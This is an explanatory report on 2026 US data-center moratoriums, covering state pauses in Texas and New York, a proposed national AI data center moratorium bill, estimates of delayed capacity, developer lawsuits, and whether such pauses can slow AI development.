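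A 25 MW cap rules out sites close to the size of today's largest AI campuses, but it would still allow one with about 7,000 Blackwell Ultras, or one as large as the 22 MW cluster that trained GPT-4. The cap is therefore sensible for a town concerned about the load on its substation, but it is a poor way to control what AI companies can develop.

### Electricity bills, water and noise

The official texts say little about the dangers of AI. In his August letter, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), Abbott lists affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for communities as priorities. He also praises the jobs and investment that come with leadership in technology, so he was evidently not trying to slow AI. New York's order, as summarized in isoclivecivic's *New York State E.O. 62* (2026), cites electricity and water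 use, effects on local surroundings, grid reliability, and the risk that other customers will pay for infrastructure nobody uses.

Opponents in local campaigns raised similar concerns. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Capital B that residents almost always brought up utility bills and data centers (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Other opponents objected to noise and the loss of land. Many in Memphis and elsewhere also want a say over industrial pollution in Black neighborhoods.

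Some evidence supports the worry about bills. A Cornell University study cited by Arshad estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20 percent in California's southern Bay Area and about 17 percent around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so a 20 percent increase would add 6 to 10 percent to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on. The study also found that data centers on four grids paid $3.12 billion, or 38 percent, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth. The 2024 Virginia study, by contrast, found that data centers there were paying the full cost of their service.

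Some voters probably want to slow AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters feared AI itself. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area, but they may be willing to have them built elsewhere.

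These motives affect how long the restrictions are likely to last. A company can answer a complaint about bills by paying for its own power lines, or a complaint about water by changing its cooling system. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks the models are dangerous. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that most of the winning candidates for governor had campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs rather than on stopping them.

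### The bill for a national moratorium

On March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes its purpose as slowing AI so that democracy can catch up. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

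The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* cites AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that they would support slowing down or pausing if others did the same. Neither man mentions electricity or data centers in the quoted remarks, so the sponsors themselves made the step from slowing AI to stopping construction.

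The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover any data center above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack. The rack test is easy to meet, since a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack draws 145 kilowatts. Work already under way would have to stop too, even on approved projects.

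Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public
- protect electricity customers and the environment, and let affected communities reject a data center
- require union jobs at new data centers and end their public subsidies

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress might agree on safety testing and still spend years arguing about how to share the wealth, so a moratorium passed because of AI risk could stay in force after Congress had addressed that risk.

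Data centers already running could stay on under the bill. At the leading sites, computing has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and computing per watt 1.4-fold. If companies could no longer add power but could replace every chip each year, growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year. Replacing chips less often would slow it further. The bill forbids "upgrading" without defining it, so a court might have to decide whether installing new chips counts.

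The reporting rules also address the local complaints more than the fear of AI. The Energy Department would publish quarterly figures on each site's water, energy, noise, emissions and wages, but wouldn't have to include the number of chips or the models trained there. It could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, but only on matters related to the moratorium and these reports.

To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would cut off most of the world, including allies, though chips already abroad would keep running.

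The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it, according to AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Democrats have since won control of both chambers. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### How much construction the pauses have delayed

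Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis compared the active restrictions with the records of thousands of US data center projects. SemiAnalysis found that about 21 GW of planned data centers lay in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to open late. Those 2.3 GW are about 6 percent of the 38 GW of IT power that it expects to open nationwide in 2027.

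Most of the moratoriums had little effect because they only stop new applications. A project that already has its permits can continue, and a six-month pause doesn't delay a developer who won't need a permit for a year. Some moratoriums also don't cover the land a project is on. Michigan had 45 moratoriums but almost no affected projects, and a Google campus there is on land already zoned for data processing. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, one township adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a necessary approval, which delayed the approval into 2027.

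The SemiAnalysis count leaves out the Texas permit pause, which Rystad modeled separately. Rystad expects the United States to add 121 GW of data centers from 2027 to 2030, and estimates how much of that a new Texas pause would delay by at least three months:

| Texas policy | Capacity delayed |
|---|---:|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| Pause from January 19 until new rules in September 2027 | About 3 GW |
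| The same, with permits taking 6 to 8 months afterward | About 7 GW |
| Pause extended by another year | Over 10 GW |

With the extra year, the country would have about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects it to add 49 GW over 2029 and 2030, or about 2 GW a month, so the pause would put national growth three or four months behind:

7 GW ÷ 2 GW a month = 3.5 months

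Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. It also finds that slow construction already delays far more capacity than the pauses do, pushing nearly a third of what was expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

Data Center Watch lists a Bloomberg article that values the disrupted projects at $68 billion. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, which includes the chips, that would be 1.4 GW, but it could be about 6 GW if the $68 billion covers construction without chips. Either amount is a small part of the planned total, and a disrupted project may still open.

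Delaying data centers may also reduce computing by less than these numbers suggest. If memory remains scarce until late 2027, as Patel expects, some of the delayed data centers would have waited for chips anyway. Delays would affect AI more once chips became plentiful again.

These forecasts mostly cover 2027 to 2030, and many of the projects were well advanced before the backlash began. A developer choosing a site for 2031 may avoid places with recent bans or drop the project entirely, and a list of delayed projects would include neither decision.

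### Whether projects move or leave the grid

There is little evidence on where refused projects go. After visiting Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of *The Economist*, whom Tom's Hardware cites, guessed that moratoriums would affect where data centers are built more than whether they are built. Local governments expect them to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, and Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached nearby towns. If each refusal leads neighboring governments to adopt their own, local bans could eventually close a whole region to data centers.

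Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, notes that many jurisdictions around the world already have moratoriums. Amsterdam paused new data centers because its grid was full. Its planned capacity is 29 percent of its operating capacity, compared with 154 percent in Frankfurt, which has about the same operating capacity. Amsterdam's restrictions and its ten-year wait for power have probably kept new projects out, but the comparison can't show whether those projects moved to Frankfurt, left Europe or were never built.

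A pause on grid connections alone also encourages developers to install their own generators. In Bloom Energy's survey, more than 60 percent said they planned to do so if the grid was unavailable, though Bloom sells such equipment. According to Rystad, about half of Texas's planned capacity would have at least some of its own generation. Texas's September pause on air and stormwater permits also covered these projects, and a new pause would cover most of them again. Some developers may try to get their stormwater permits before January 19 so they can clear land in the meantime.

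AI companies might also use smaller sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for data centers of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt-scale projects face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. These would fall below New York's threshold, and some would fit under the 25 MW caps in Ohio. Replacing one gigawatt would take 40 sites of 25 MW, which is awkward for a large training run but more practical for answering users' requests.

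### Lawsuits over moratoriums

Developers have challenged moratoriums in state and federal courts. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West sued Chatham County over a 12-month pause that blocked its planned 750 MW project. The company says it had already invested $11 million and acquired a legal right to continue, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). If a court agrees, the county could not refuse this project but could still refuse later ones.

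Other developers argue that a moratorium takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. A federal lawsuit against Hill County, Texas, seeks $100 million on this basis, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap reports that the developer DC Blox's August lawsuit over Nashville's zoning moratorium is one of several federal cases challenging the constitutionality of such pauses. The law firm Vorys explains that a temporary restriction isn't automatically a taking, but courts can consider how long it lasts. A six-month pause to write zoning rules should therefore be easier to defend than one that runs for years. Even without a ruling, a $100 million claim could discourage a small county from adopting a moratorium.

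### Who loses first

Speculative developers probably suffer most, because they have no customer to cover the cost of waiting. Utilities also increasingly want large commitments from them. From January, Virginia will require 14-year contracts and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 500 MW site, the collateral could reach $750 million, about 3 percent of the $25 billion cost of the site and its chips. A frontier AI company can afford that, but a developer hoping to sell a site before finding a customer usually can't.

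A moratorium may benefit owners of existing data centers. National Law Review reports early market commentary that sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable and that their owners could charge higher rents. If a moratorium made computing scarce, small companies and university researchers who rent it would run short before the leading AI companies, which own data centers or have long contracts. New York's exemption for research protects some of these users, but only at sites built mainly for research. A moratorium meant to restrain frontier AI could therefore strengthen the leading AI companies, at least for the first few years.

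Communities that refuse a data center also give up some income. Oracle representatives say that the Abilene campus will bring the city about $30 million a year, even after a tax reduction, and 1,000 long-term jobs. The Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people are needed to run it, according to Kern. Tax revenue is probably a better reason for a town to accept a data center than jobs are.

### The dispute over using a pause as a brake on AI

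Supporters of a pause can point out that officials can already refuse permits, without any agreement on how to test a model or new technology inside the chips. The public can also see whether construction has stopped, but not what happens inside an AI laboratory. Governors can act quickly, as Abbott and Hochul did without waiting for their legislatures, though they or their successors can end a pause just as quickly.

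The strongest objection is that a pause is poorly targeted. Without an exemption, it blocks a hospital company's data center as well as an AI laboratory's, yet it lets companies keep training new models at the most capable existing sites. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors faster technological progress, argues that opposition may raise costs and lengthen timelines, but that construction will continue as long as investors expect a profit. The evidence so far supports this argument for local and state pauses. It is less relevant to a national ban, which would leave companies no other state to move to.

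Critics also fear that the United States would lose its lead over China if it slowed down. Short delays are unlikely to do that, because China is limited by chips rather than power. A national ban lasting several years would threaten the lead more, since Chinese chip factories could catch up by then. Without strict export controls, a ban would also send American chips to the Gulf and other places with spare power, where US regulators would have less control over them.
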